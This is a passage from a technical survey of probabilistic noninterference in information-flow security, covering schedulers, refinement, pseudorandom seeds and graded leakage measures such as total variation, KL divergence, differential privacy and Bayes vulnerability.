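In these programs, the scheduler is the only source of randomness. In a companion work, *Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow cover threads that make random choices of their own. They checked the proofs in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical arguments. The work covers only uniform scheduling and does not allow a program to create new threads as it runs.

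### Schedulers with too much information

When a program makes random choices, a model of it must specify whether the scheduler can depend on the results. The usual mathematical models allow this, because they define a scheduler as any function from the complete history of a run to the next step. A protocol counts as secure only if it is secure under every such function, including those that depend on secret random choices.

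*Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) shows that this can make a secure protocol appear insecure. In its example, a receiver tosses a fair coin to decide which of two senders to accept a message from. The receiver then sends the same public signal, "ok", in either case, so the signal should not reveal the sender.

Now suppose that two observers are waiting for the signal, only one of them can receive it, and the scheduler chooses which. If the scheduler gives the signal to the first observer when the first sender succeeded, and to the second observer otherwise, the observers learn with certainty which sender succeeded. All of this information comes from the scheduler's access to the coin toss.

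Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi restrict the scheduler by attaching labels to the actions of a protocol. A scheduler can select an action only by its label, and its later choices can depend only on which labels are available. If both outcomes of a coin toss lead to actions with the same labels, the scheduler can't treat them differently. A designer can therefore hide some random choices from the scheduler and leave others visible. The labels must still be precise enough that each selection identifies a single action.

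The method has been applied to the dining cryptographers, a protocol due to David Chaum. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or an outsider, called the master, is paying. The cryptographers want to find out whether the master is paying, but if one of them is paying, they don't want to reveal which one. Each cryptographer tosses a fair coin that one neighbour can also see, so everyone sees two coins. Those who are not paying say "agree" if their two coins match and "disagree" if they differ. A cryptographer who is paying says the opposite.

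If a cryptographer is paying, the number of "disagree" announcements is odd. Four patterns of announcements are then possible, and each comes from two of the eight possible results of the coin tosses, so each has probability 1/4 whoever is paying. But the order of the announcements is also public, so a scheduler with access to the payer's identity can reveal it by making that person speak first.

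With suitable labels, the scheduler can still choose the order, but not on the basis of who is paying or how the coins landed. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prove that, for every scheduler S of this kind and every sequence of announcements o,

P(o | S, cryptographer 1 pays) = P(o | S, cryptographer 2 pays) = P(o | S, cryptographer 3 pays).

Different schedulers may produce different distributions, but for any one scheduler the three rows are identical. When nobody knows the probability that each person pays, a second scheduler chooses the payer independently of the first, and the distribution must again be the same for every choice.

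Earlier work had avoided the problem by ignoring the order of the announcements. That works for the dining cryptographers, but it wouldn't help in the example with two senders, where the leak comes from who receives the signal.

### Recent work on open choices and coin tosses

*Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo, 2025) combines the two kinds of choice in a model that alternates between open choices and coin tosses. It compares the system with all secret actions blocked to the same system with secret actions allowed but hidden from the observer. The two versions must be bisimilar in a sense suited to open choices. For each step one version can take, some scheduler must be able to bring the other to an equivalent state with probability 1. As before, coin tosses from equivalent states must lead into each class of states with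 the same probability.

This comparison can miss leaks that a secret user causes deliberately. In one of their examples, a system performs a public action and then does one of three things, chosen openly:

- It stops.
- It tosses a fair coin to choose between the public outputs a and b.
- It tosses a fair coin to choose between two secret actions, one of which leads to a and the other to b.

The third option looks like the first if a secret user blocks both secret actions, and like the second if the user allows both. But if the user allows only the action that leads to *a*, the third option outputs *a* with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. Neither of the other options behaves like that, so the user's decision can affect what the public sees. Esposito and colleagues therefore also define a stronger property that considers every possible secret user.

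The analysis extends to systems that can undo their steps. These systems need a stricter form of bisimulation, because undoing a step can reveal information that running forwards does not.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) restricts the scheduler more than Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi do. It is meant for proving randomized algorithms correct rather than for protecting secrets. It models the scheduler as an infinite tape of choices written before any coin toss. Each time the program reaches an open choice, it reads the next entry on the tape.

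For example, suppose a computer has two pages of data and can hold only one in fast memory. Whenever a program requests the missing page, the computer tosses a coin to decide which page to hold next. An adversary who knows the results of the coin tosses can always request the missing page. If the requests are fixed in advance, each one misses with probability 1/2, and the probability of n misses in a row is 1/2ⁿ.

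Even a tape written in advance can leak the result of a coin toss. Chen and colleagues consider a program that tosses a coin x and, only if x = 0, reads an entry from the tape into y. In either case, it then reads the next entry into z. Suppose the tape begins with 1, 0. If x = 1, z gets the first entry, 1. If x = 0, y uses up that entry and z gets the second, 0. So z always equals x, although whoever wrote the tape knew nothing about the toss.

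The round-robin leak is similar, since the value of x determines how many turns A takes before it assigns to y. In both cases, a fixed schedule reveals the secret because the secret affects how far the program has advanced through the schedule.

Chen and colleagues' logic therefore tracks whether each random value is still private or may have leaked. A value stays private as long as it is statistically independent of the program's position on the tape. The rules let one conclude that later open choices are independent of a value only while that value is private. In the program above, the position depends on x after the first branch, so x counts as leaked. Chen and colleagues used the logic to verify the paging algorithm and a protocol for electing a leader, and checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

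## Why can fixing an open or random choice make a secure system insecure?

Refinement means replacing a description that leaves choices open with one that settles some of them. Programmers do it whenever they turn a specification into code. By the usual definition, a program refines a specification if, for every input, the specification allows everything the program can do.

Suppose x is a secret bit, y is a public variable, and the specification is "set y to 0 or 1". The observer may see either value whatever x is, so the specification satisfies possibilistic noninterference. A programmer then implements it as "set y to x". This is a legal refinement because y is still always set to 0 or 1, but an observer who sees y now learns x.

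Refinement may remove possible outputs separately for each secret. Here both secrets start with the possible outputs {0, 1}, and the programmer reduces one set to {0} and the other to {1}. The round-robin scheduler narrowed the possible outputs of the two-thread race in the same way.

This problem is called the refinement paradox, which Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, credits to Jacob's *Security Specifications* (1988). Morgan gives an example with no public output. A specification allows a secret to have either of two values, and the programmer always gives it the same one. By the usual definition this is an improvement because the program is more predictable, but anyone who has read the program now knows the secret.

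McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, don't think it is really a paradox that fixing an open choice can make a secure system insecure. Ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody finds that puzzling. Their measure of leakage assumes each open choice is settled in the worst way, so "set y to 0 or 1" leaks one bit, as much as "set y to x".

A fair coin toss, unlike an open choice, cannot be refined to a fixed value. McIver and Morgan represent the result of a program as a set of probability distributions. For "set y to 0 or 1", the set contains every distribution over the two values, and a refinement may keep any of them. For "toss a fair coin to set y", the set contains only the 50/50 distribution, so the only refinement is another fair coin toss.

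### Requiring a deterministic public view

Bill Roscoe, who worked on CSP, thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to defend a process as secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. Lowe's *Semantic models for information flow* (2004) gives an example of such a process, which either copies every secret input to the public user or does anything at all. In a standard model of CSP, this is the same as a process that may do anything, since "anything" includes copying secrets. Yet that process satisfies a security condition of Ryan's, because the public user can never rule out any event.

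Roscoe's solution is to require the public view to be deterministic. A process fails if, with the secret user's events removed from the record, the same public events can leave it able to perform some further public event in one run and refusing that event in another. In a process that passes, the secret user cannot change what the public user sees, and the public view contains no open choice that an implementer could resolve insecurely.

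The condition rejects many harmless systems. Lowe's simplest example has no secret user, but it fails because it chooses between two public outputs. A machine that ignores its secret users and shows the public the result of a coin toss fails for the same reason.

Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, apply the idea to programs with threads. Let m and m′ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets. The possibilistic condition and observational determinism then differ in one word:

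- Possibilistic: for every run of m, *some* run of m′ looks the same to the observer, and vice versa.
- Observational determinism: for every run of m, *every* run of m′ looks the same to the observer.

Removing runs can break the first condition, because the matching run may be among those removed. The second condition holds under any choice of scheduler, since the runs that remain still look the same.

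To meet this condition, Zdancewic and Myers forbid races. If two threads use the same memory location and at least one writes to it, the program must fix the order. This rules out the two-thread race, and also a program in which one thread sets a public variable to true while another sets it to false, even though neither thread touches a secret. Zdancewic and Myers explain how even that program could leak. The code for one assignment might share a block of the processor's fast memory with data that another program reads only when a secret has a certain value, so the secret could affect which assignment comes last.

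Threads may still write to different locations in any order. Another thread could detect the order only by reading those locations while they change, which would be a race. Zdancewic and Myers expect a ban on races to restrict programmers only slightly, because most races are bugs anyway. In their language, threads communicate by sending messages.

Their condition allows a thread to loop for a number of steps that depends on a secret and then write to a public variable, which several earlier type systems forbid. Someone outside the system could learn about the secret by timing the delay, and a loop that never ends could reveal about one bit. Zdancewic and Myers accept both leaks because they consider them hard to prevent and less dangerous than leaks between programs on the same machine.

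The main drawback of observational determinism for randomized systems is that it doesn't allow public outputs to be random. An encryption program that draws a fresh key for each message produces different ciphertexts from the same starting state, so it violates observational determinism however good the encryption is.

### When the choice is made

Lowe keeps open choices but asks whether the secret user could influence them. Consider two systems with a secret button and a public light:

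- In system 1, the secret user first presses the button or leaves it alone. The system then makes an open choice whether to turn on the light.
- In system 2, the system makes the open choice about the light first, and the secret user then presses the button or not.

An implementer of system 1 could turn on the light after a press and leave it off otherwise. In system 2, the choice is made before the secret user acts, so the light can't depend on the button. Lowe therefore counts only system 1 as insecure. By the same reasoning, "set y to 0 or 1" is safe only if the system chooses y before the secret arrives.

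The standard models of CSP do not distinguish these two systems, so Lowe built a more detailed one. Each step of a process carries a marker, and an imaginary "demon" settles the open choices by ranking the markers. A choice that could come up either before or after an unrelated secret event has the same marker in both places, so the demon must settle it the same way. In system 1, the choice after a press and the choice without one have different markers, so the demon may settle them differently.

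O'Neill and colleagues use a simpler device for ordinary programs, a list of 0s and 1s fixed in advance. The list settles open choices, as the tape does for Chen and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues' condition, noninterference under refinement, requires that for every such list, the public sees the same thing whatever strategy the secret user follows.

This catches some refinement attacks that the possibilistic definition misses. Consider a program that chooses between "set y to 0" and "set y to 1" if x = 0, and between the same two options in reverse order if x = 1. In either case, y can be 0 or 1. But if the next entry on the list selects the first option, y equals x, so the program fails.

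"Set y to 0 or 1" passes, because for any given list y is the same whatever x is. The public user may still see different values on different runs, which observational determinism would not allow. However, the lists cannot represent the programmer who writes "set y to x", because that choice depends on a variable whose value is known only when the program runs. O'Neill and colleagues say their model covers choices settled by a compiler but not those settled at run time, which they leave for future work. A program that passes is therefore safe only if whoever settles its choices does so without access to the secret.

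Like the possibilistic condition, this one does not account for frequencies, so O'Neill and colleagues add a probabilistic version. For every list of open choices, each sequence of public events must have the same probability under any two secret strategies.

A simple type system enforces both versions, even though its rules contain no probabilities. The rules are much the same as Volpano and Smith's, but without the "protect" command.

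### Refinements that reveal no more

Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead of the definition of security. In his Shadow semantics, a program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The shadow is the set of values that h could still have, given everything the observer has seen. An implementation may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it.

More precisely, suppose the implementation can end with values v and h and shadow H₁. The specification must then be able to end with the same v and h and a shadow H₀ such that

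H₀ ⊆ H₁.

The specification "choose h from {0, 1} in one hidden step" always ends with the shadow {0, 1}. The program "set h to 0" ends with the shadow {0}, and {0, 1} is not a subset of {0}, so the program is no longer a legal refinement. The rule also forbids replacing "set y to 0 or 1" with "set y to x", because y would then reduce the shadow of x to a single value. Replacing "set y to 0 or 1" with "set y to 0" is still legal, because the shadow of x stays at {0, 1}.

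Programmers can thus go on refining open choices, and they can refine one part of a program without checking the rest again. In return, they have to assume a powerful observer. Morgan derives this from a small example with two bits, v and h:

1. Start with "set v to h; set v to 0; set v to 0 or 1".
2. The last command overwrites the one before it, so "set v to 0" makes no difference and can go. This leaves "set v to h; set v to 0 or 1".
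3. Leaving v alone is one way to give it the value 0 or 1, so the last command can go too. This leaves "set v to h".

The final program reveals h. If refinement must never reveal more than the original program does, the first program must already reveal h, even though it immediately overwrites v. Morgan therefore assumes that the observer remembers every past value of the visible variables.

By a similar argument, the observer must also see which branch a program takes. The program "If h = 0, do nothing, otherwise do nothing" then counts as revealing whether h is 0. Morgan compares this observer to someone stepping through the program in a debugger with the values of the hidden variables blanked out.

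### From a possibilistic proof to a probabilistic one

Shadows are sets, so a proof about them shows only which secrets remain possible, not how likely each one is. *Abstractions of non-interference security* (Hoang, McIver and colleagues, 2014) works out when such a proof also holds for probabilities. This is useful because proofs about sets are much easier to automate than calculations with real numbers.

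Their main requirement is that, after any observation, all the secrets in the shadow are equally likely. Four restrictions on the program ensure this, provided they are equally likely at the start:

- The program assigns each hidden variable only once.
- If it draws a hidden variable at random, it draws uniformly from a set whose size does not depend on other hidden values.
- If it draws a visible variable from a set that depends on a secret, any two of these sets that overlap have the same size.
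- When it discards temporary variables, each remaining secret matches the same number of discarded values.

To see why the third restriction matters, suppose h is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and the program picks v at random from {0, h}. If h = 0, v is always 0, and otherwise v is 0 half the time. An observer who sees v = 0 can't rule out any value of h, but should now give h = 0 a probability of 1/2 and the other two values 1/4 each.

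These restrictions don't fix how often each observation occurs. Hoang and colleagues compare two programs. The first draws h uniformly from {0, 1, 2} and publishes whether h is odd. The second tosses two fair coins. If they differ, it sets h to 1 and publishes "odd". If they agree, it draws h from {0, 2} and publishes "even". In both programs "odd" leaves the shadow {1} and "even" leaves {0, 2}, but the observer learns h exactly with probability 1/3 in the first program and 1/2 in the second.

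The promotion theorem therefore adds two conditions. Neither program may change the secret it starts with, and in at least one of them, different observations must leave shadows with no value in common. Suppose the secret is uniform over a set H, and the possible observations divide H into the parts H₁, …, Hₙ. Then

P(observation i) = |Hᵢ| / |H|.

The formula holds because each secret leads to just one of these parts and all secrets are equally likely. The sizes of the sets therefore determine all the probabilities, and an observer's best single guess is right with probability n / |H|. If a specification and an implementation meet the conditions and have the same shadows, they also have the same probabilities.

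Hoang and colleagues apply this to private information retrieval, in which a user looks up a record in a public database without revealing which one. A scheme by Benny Chor and colleagues uses two copies of the database whose operators do not collude. Suppose the database holds four bits and the user wants the third. The request is 0010, where a 1 marks a wanted bit. A database answers any request with the xor of the marked bits.

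The user draws a random string, say 1011, and sends it to the first copy. The second copy gets 1011 xor 0010, which is 1001. The first copy returns record 1 xor record 3 xor record 4, and the second returns record 1 xor record 4. The xor of the two answers is record 3. Each copy on its own receives a uniformly random string, whichever record the user wants.

In the one-line specification, the user obtains the answer in secret. Hoang and colleagues refine it in four steps into the full protocol, as seen by the operator of one copy. They used Rodin, a tool that breaks such refinements into small proof tasks. Rodin proved all but 43 of the 449 tasks automatically, and those 43 needed some human help. Because the protocol meets the restrictions, this proof about sets also establishes the probabilities.

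The programs may not contain loops, and the observer may watch but not interfere. Hoang and colleagues also say that the protocol's security depends on the quality of its random source. If the random bits were heavily biased, the operator of the second copy could guess most of the request, as with the cipher whose key bits are nearly always 0. Every request would still be possible, so only the assumption of uniform draws rules out this case.

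### Who knows the coin?

The retrieval protocol hides each bit of the request with a random bit. The simplest program of this kind has a secret bit x, tosses a fair coin r and publishes

y = x xor r.

Whatever x is, y is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, so the program satisfies probabilistic noninterference. If r is 1 with probability q instead, the total variation distance between the distributions of y for the two values of x is |1 − 2q|, which is 0 only when q = 1/2.

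If r is always 0, y equals x, and if r is always 1, y is the opposite of x. Both programs reveal the secret completely, but choosing between them with a hidden, fair coin toss reveals nothing. An observer who knows r can recover x by computing y xor r.

When r is an open choice instead of a coin toss, the program still passes the possibilistic test, but an implementer is allowed to set r to 0 every time, so the program fails noninterference under refinement. When r is a coin toss, McIver and Morgan's model does not allow a refinement to fix it.

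Morgan's Encryption Lemma shows that publishing x xor r reveals nothing about x if the program keeps r hidden and then discards it. The Shadow semantics also allows the opposite order, in which the program first chooses the published bit y openly and then sets the hidden bit r to x xor y. In that order, y clearly reveals nothing about x, since the program chose y without using x.

The program can leak if the sender sees r before choosing x, even if the observer never learns r. The sender can then cancel r out and send any bit, as in Wittbold and Johnson's program. Wittbold and Johnson also described a more elaborate system in 1990, restated by Lowe, with two hidden bits, k₁ and k₂. If the secret user enters a query, they see k₁, the public user sees k₂, and the system replaces k₂. If the secret user enters a bit x, the public user sees x xor k₁, and the system replaces both hidden bits.

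Any sequence of secret inputs is compatible with any sequence of public outputs, so the system satisfies nondeducibility. But the secret user can send a bit z by first querying k₁ and then entering k₁ xor z, so that the public user sees z. Repeating this sends one bit for every two outputs, and the public user ignores the other output.

Roscoe distinguished a spy, who tries to learn what the secret user is doing, from a mole, who has access to secrets and passes them out. A spy who sees only y learns nothing about x, even if the sender knows r, but a mole who knows r can use y as a perfect channel. In the simpler program that O'Neill and colleagues discuss, deleting the line that shows the random bit to the secret user restores probabilistic noninterference. Their type system still rejects the repaired program because the published value is computed from a secret.

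The order of events matters too. A secret user who sees r only after entering x cannot choose x based on r, unless they can predict r.

### Seeds

Most programs that "toss coins" use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed rule that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of bits. The seed determines the whole stream, so the program is deterministic to anyone who knows the seed and the rule. An observer who knows both can compute every r in advance and decrypt every published bit. A mole who knows the seed can choose each x to send whatever they like, even if the program never displays r.

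Even when an observer doesn't know the seed, a generator's output can hide less than real coin tosses would. For example, suppose a toy generator with a one-bit seed turns 0 into 01 and 1 into 10, and its output is used to hide a two-bit message. An observer who sees 01 knows the message was either 00 or 11, and can rule out 01 and 10.

More generally, a k-bit seed allows at most 2ᵏ streams, so at most 2ᵏ messages are compatible with what the observer sees. If the message is longer than the seed, the observer can rule out some messages, and the program fails even the possibilistic definition. With a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit message, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages remain possible.

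In practice, a good generator can still be safe, because the observer would have to try an infeasible number of seeds to find those candidates. But this safety depends on the observer's computing power, which the definitions of noninterference do not limit. Gray and Syverson explicitly give their senders and receivers unlimited computing power, and Hoang and colleagues note that their formalism cannot express how hard something is to compute.

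Some programs remain secure even if everyone knows the seed. If a program ignores x and publishes r, knowing r in advance tells the observer nothing about x. To test for this stronger kind of security, hold the random bits fixed and compare the secrets. With r now standing for the entire stream, the condition is

P(o | s, r) = P(o | s′, r) for all secrets s and s′, every output o and every stream r.

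If a system satisfies probabilistic noninterference for every fixed value of r, and r is independent of the secret, then averaging over r gives ordinary probabilistic noninterference. The converse is false. Suppose the system outputs x xor r, where x is a secret bit and r is a fair random bit. Averaged over r, the output distribution is the same for both values of x, but for any fixed r, the output depends on x.

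A program can fail this stronger test without encrypting anything. If secret and public choices draw from one pseudorandom stream, a choice made only for some secrets shifts all later choices along the stream, as on Chen and colleagues' tape. Anyone who knows the seed may then be able to detect the shift.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend separate streams for secret and public choices. The number of secret choices then does not affect which bits the public choices use, so knowing the public stream's seed does not help the observer detect the secret choices.

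## How different may two output distributions be before an observer learns something?

No cash machine can satisfy probabilistic noninterference, because anyone can type a random PIN and whether the machine pays out depends on the secret PIN. Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky say in *Approximate Non-Interference* that real systems hardly ever achieve the exact property, and they use a cash machine to illustrate an approximate one. If there are m possible PINs and a spy types one at random, two machines with different PINs respond differently only if the spy types one of those two. The probability of any particular result therefore differs between the machines by at most 1/m, or 0.0001 for four-digit PINs. Di Pierro and colleagues think it reasonable to regard such a machine as secure. The machine fails the possibilistic test, because "7315, then cash" can occur only if the PIN is 7315.

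The usual graded definition puts a limit δ on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event. A system satisfies δ-approximate noninterference if, for all secrets s and s′,

TV(P(· | s), P(· | s′)) ≤ δ.

If δ = 0, this is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state much the same condition for language-model agents, programs that let a language model send email or use other tools. Their limit must hold for every pair of secrets and in every context the agent may encounter. They use it as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their own system meets it.

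Di Pierro and colleagues instead limit the largest difference in the probability of any single output. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) similarly measures probabilistic noninterference by the worst-case difference in output probabilities between runs with the same public input. This number can be misleadingly small for systems with many outputs. Suppose a system prints a random even number below 10,000 under one secret and a random odd one under another. No output's probability differs by more than 0.0002, but the total variation distance is 1, and an observer can tell the secrets apart from one output.

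### The best guess after one observation

Suppose that two secrets are equally likely. The observer picks a set A of outputs, guesses s if the output is in A and guesses s′ otherwise. The guess is right with probability

½ · P(A | s) + ½ · (1 − P(A | s′)) = ½ + ½ · (P(A | s) − P(A | s′)) ≤ ½ + δ/2.

If the distance is exactly δ, the best choice of A reaches this limit. With δ = 0.01, the observer is right at most 50.5% of the time.

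A similar bound holds for any number of secrets and any starting beliefs. Let A_s be the set of outputs that lead the observer to guess s, and pick any secret s₀ for comparison. Since P(A_s | s) is at most P(A_s | s₀) + δ,

Summing over all secrets s gives Σ P(s) · P(A_s | s) ≤ Σ P(s) · P(A_s | s₀) + δ ≤ max P(s) + δ.

The last step holds because the sets A_s don't overlap, so their probabilities under s₀ add up to at most 1. One observation therefore raises the chance of a correct guess by at most δ. The PIN printer comes very close to this limit. Its distance is 0.5, and one output raises the chance from 0.0001 to 0.50005.

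An observer cannot increase the distance by processing the output, because any event about the processed output is also an event about the original one. Li and colleagues compare raw outputs, so the condition also covers a secret that leaves the system encoded, paraphrased or split into pieces.

The distance depends on how the observer can interact with the system. In an example from Di Pierro and colleagues, program A posts two messages, c and d, in random order, and program B posts both at once. The final contents of the message board are the same. But suppose a spy program runs alongside and reacts to one message, picking c with probability 2/3 if both are there. Next to B, it always finds both, so it reacts to c with probability 2/3. Next to A, it may run after only one message has appeared. If each program is equally likely to take the next step, the spy reacts to c with probability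 5/6 when c comes first and 1/3 when d does. The average is 7/12, which is 1/12 less than next to B. Di Pierro and colleagues therefore define their measure relative to a class of spies.

### Repeated observations

A spy who can run the unknown program many times can count how often the reaction to c occurs and choose the program whose expected frequency is closer. Di Pierro and colleagues estimate that the spy is right about 60% of the time after 9 runs and about 84% after 144.

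The same method gives the number of tosses an observer needs to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 0.50 from one with probability 0.51. Let p be 0.50 and let ε be the difference, 0.01. After n tosses, the share of heads is approximately normally distributed around the coin's true probability, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). (Using 0.51 for p makes almost no difference.) The observer guesses the 0.51 coin if the share is above 0.505, halfway between the two. An error then requires the share to be off by at least ε/2. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5%, so for a 5% error rate each way we need

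ε/2 = 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives n = (2 · 1.645 · 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 27,000.

Because ε is squared, a difference one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many tosses, about 2.7 million.

However, total variation distance alone doesn't determine how many observations an observer needs. Suppose a service never prints "error" under one secret and prints it 1% of the time under another. The distance is 0.01, as with the coins, but a single "error" rules out the first secret. If the second secret is the true one, 299 replies will include at least one "error" with probability 95%.

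A better guide is the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))², summing over all outputs o.

This is about 0.0001 for the two coins and 0.01 for the service. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog recall in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) that the number of independent samples needed to bring the sum of the two error rates below, say, 10% is 1/H² up to constant factors. That accounts for the roughly hundredfold difference between the two examples. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives a formula that also covers unequal error rates, which apply when an observer can tolerate missing a secret but not making a false accusation.

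These counts are for an observer who knows both distributions exactly. If each coin's probability of heads might be off by 0.005, both could be 0.505, and no number of tosses would separate them. Vallinayagam and colleagues study observers whose data may be contaminated in this way. Contamination well below H² changes the required number of samples by at most a constant factor. At higher levels, a slight increase in contamination can sharply raise the number of samples needed for some pairs of distributions. An observer who slightly underestimates the contamination can have a test no better than guessing, however much data they collect.

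A designer can't rely on the observer being ignorant of the two distributions, so a guarantee should hold even if the observer knows them exactly. If the distributions of each observation are at most δ apart given everything seen before, the distributions of k observations together are at most kδ apart. This bound is valid but often loose. For 100 tosses of the two coins it gives 1, which guarantees nothing, while the true distance is about 0.08.

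### Long outputs

A single output may itself be a long sequence. Language models, for instance, produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For sequences, the most convenient measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) · ln(P(o) / Q(o)), summing over all outputs o.

The logarithm measures how strongly an output favours P over Q, and D is its average when P is the true distribution. Both are measured in nats.

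Let P be the distribution of whole texts under secret s and Q the distribution under s′. The probability of a text o₁, …, oₙ is a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

P(o₁, …, oₙ) = P(o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁) · … · P(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁).

The same holds for Q. Taking the logarithm of P/Q turns the two products into a sum, and averaging each term gives the chain rule: the divergence between the whole texts is the sum of the average divergences between the next-token distributions, where each comparison uses the same preceding text. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.001 nats, the total is

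1,000 · 0.001 = 1 nat.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D/2), where D is their KL divergence in nats. For one token, D is 0.001, so the distance is at most about 0.022, and an observer who starts with two equally likely secrets can guess the right one at most 51.1% of the time. For the whole text, the distance is at most 0.71 and the success rate at most 85%. If the total divergence comes from many small, roughly independent differences, a normal approximation gives an actual success rate of about 76%.

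The divergence between the two coins is about 0.0002 nats per toss, so 27,000 tosses add up to 5.4 nats. At 0.001 nats per token, the total reaches 5.4 nats after about 5,400 tokens, which takes six texts of 1,000 tokens each. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* likewise bounds an observer's errors using divergences that behave simply over repeated samples.

Individual texts can reveal much more or less than this average. The divergence is also infinite if even one output is possible under P but not under Q, however rare that output is.

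### Limits on probability ratios

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database, limits ratios of probabilities instead of differences. Applied to noninterference, it requires that for all secrets s and s′ and every event A,

P(A | s) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A | s′).

Differential privacy was originally defined for databases s and s′ that differ in one person's record. By Bayes' rule, an output can change the observer's odds between s and s′ by at most a factor of exp(ε), whatever the observer believed before. With ε = 0.01, the odds change by at most about 1%.

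The definition protects against rare but revealing outputs, which a limit on total variation distance allows. For the service that replies "error" once in a billion times under one secret and never under another, no finite ε is large enough. Any system that meets the ratio limit passes the possibilistic test. If there are finitely many secrets and outputs, a system that passes the possibilistic test also meets the ratio limit for some finite ε, but that ε may be very large. For the PIN printer, the largest ratio is 0.50005/0.00005, or 10,001, which makes ε about 9.2.

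If each of k observations meets the ratio limit ε given all earlier ones, the ratios multiply, so together the observations meet the limit kε. This total describes the worst possible sequence of outputs, which may almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5025 under one secret and 0.4975 under the other, so that ε is about 0.01. After 1,000 tosses the combined limit is 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, but only if every toss lands the same way. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves just 0.05 towards the true secret, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. About two times in three, an observer who started at 50% ends up assigning the true secret a probability between 43% and 59%.

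Because such extreme sequences are so rare, a common variant relaxes the condition to

P(A | s) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A | s′) + δ.

Setting δ to 0 gives the pure ratio limit, and setting ε to 0 gives δ-approximate noninterference. Over several observations, summing the εs and δs separately gives a valid limit for the whole sequence.

### The chance of guessing the secret

All these measures compare secrets in pairs. Bayes vulnerability instead measures the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before any output, it is the probability of the most likely secret. Afterwards it is the average, over all outputs, of the probability of the secret that then looks most likely:

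V_before = max P(s), V_after = Σ P(o) · max P(s | o), summing over all outputs o.

Hoang and colleagues work this out for their program that draws h uniformly from {0, 1, 2} and publishes whether it is odd. Before the output, a guess is right with probability 1/3. Afterwards it is certain to be right if h is odd and right half the time if h is even, so the chance is

1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

The total variation distance for this program is 1, since the output always distinguishes h = 1 from h = 0. The observer is still wrong about h a third of the time, because they cannot tell h = 0 from h = 2 by the output.

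The rise from 1/3 to 2/3 can be described as a factor of 2 or as a difference of 1/3. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give examples where each measure can mislead. If the chance of guessing a secret rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, it grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, but the secret is still practically impossible to guess. They also consider a program that publishes the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000, each of whom has a random 10-bit password. The chance of guessing the complete list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which hardly matters, while the chance of naming some user's correct password rises from about 0.001 to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, but the difference is almost 0 for the first and almost 1 for the second. Differences can mislead too. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise from 0.000001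 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is 0.3 in both cases.

Vulnerability depends on how likely each secret was to begin with, which modellers often don't know. The factor is largest when all secrets are equally likely, and then equals the sum of the largest entry in each column of the table of P(o | s). For the PIN printer this is 10,000 · 0.50005, or 5,000.5. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that this factor also covers other goals, such as guessing part of the secret or guessing it within several tries. They prove that finding the largest possible difference is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large tables. By the earlier bound, however, the difference can never exceed δ, which is easy to compute from the table.

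Low vulnerability in one program doesn't guarantee low vulnerability once the program becomes part of a larger system. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan give an example with three boxes in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*. Box 0 holds two black balls, box 1 holds one ball of each colour, and box 2 holds two white balls. A program secretly picks a box at random and shows the observer a ball from it. An observer who guesses box 2 after a white ball and box 0 after a black one is right with probability 2/3. In a second version, box 1 also holds two black balls. A white ball now proves that the program picked box 2, and a black ball leaves boxes 0 and 1 equally likely, so the observer's chance of guessing correctly is again 2/3.

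Now suppose a later step keeps only whether the box was number 2, and that fact becomes the secret. In the original version, a black ball rules out box 2 and a white ball gives it probability 2/3, so the chance of a correct guess is 5/6, compared with 1 in the second version. McIver and colleagues therefore let one program replace another only if the replacement is no more vulnerable inside any larger program.

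### Observers with limited computing power

So far the observer could perform any calculation, which is too strict a standard for most encryption. When a 128-bit seed hides a 1,000-bit message, two typical messages have no possible ciphertext in common. The total variation distance between their ciphertext distributions is then 1, even though there may be no feasible way to tell them apart. Public-key encryption also fails this standard, because an observer with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message with every possible random choice and look for a match.

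Laud (2002), in *Computationally Secure Information Flow*, responded by requiring only that public outputs be computationally independent of secret inputs. Backes and Pfitzmann (2005), in *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference*, extend the idea to systems that interact with their users over time. In their definition, a secret user receives a random bit b and tries to send it to a public user, who outputs a guess b*. The number k is a security parameter, such as the length of a key. There are three levels of noninterference:

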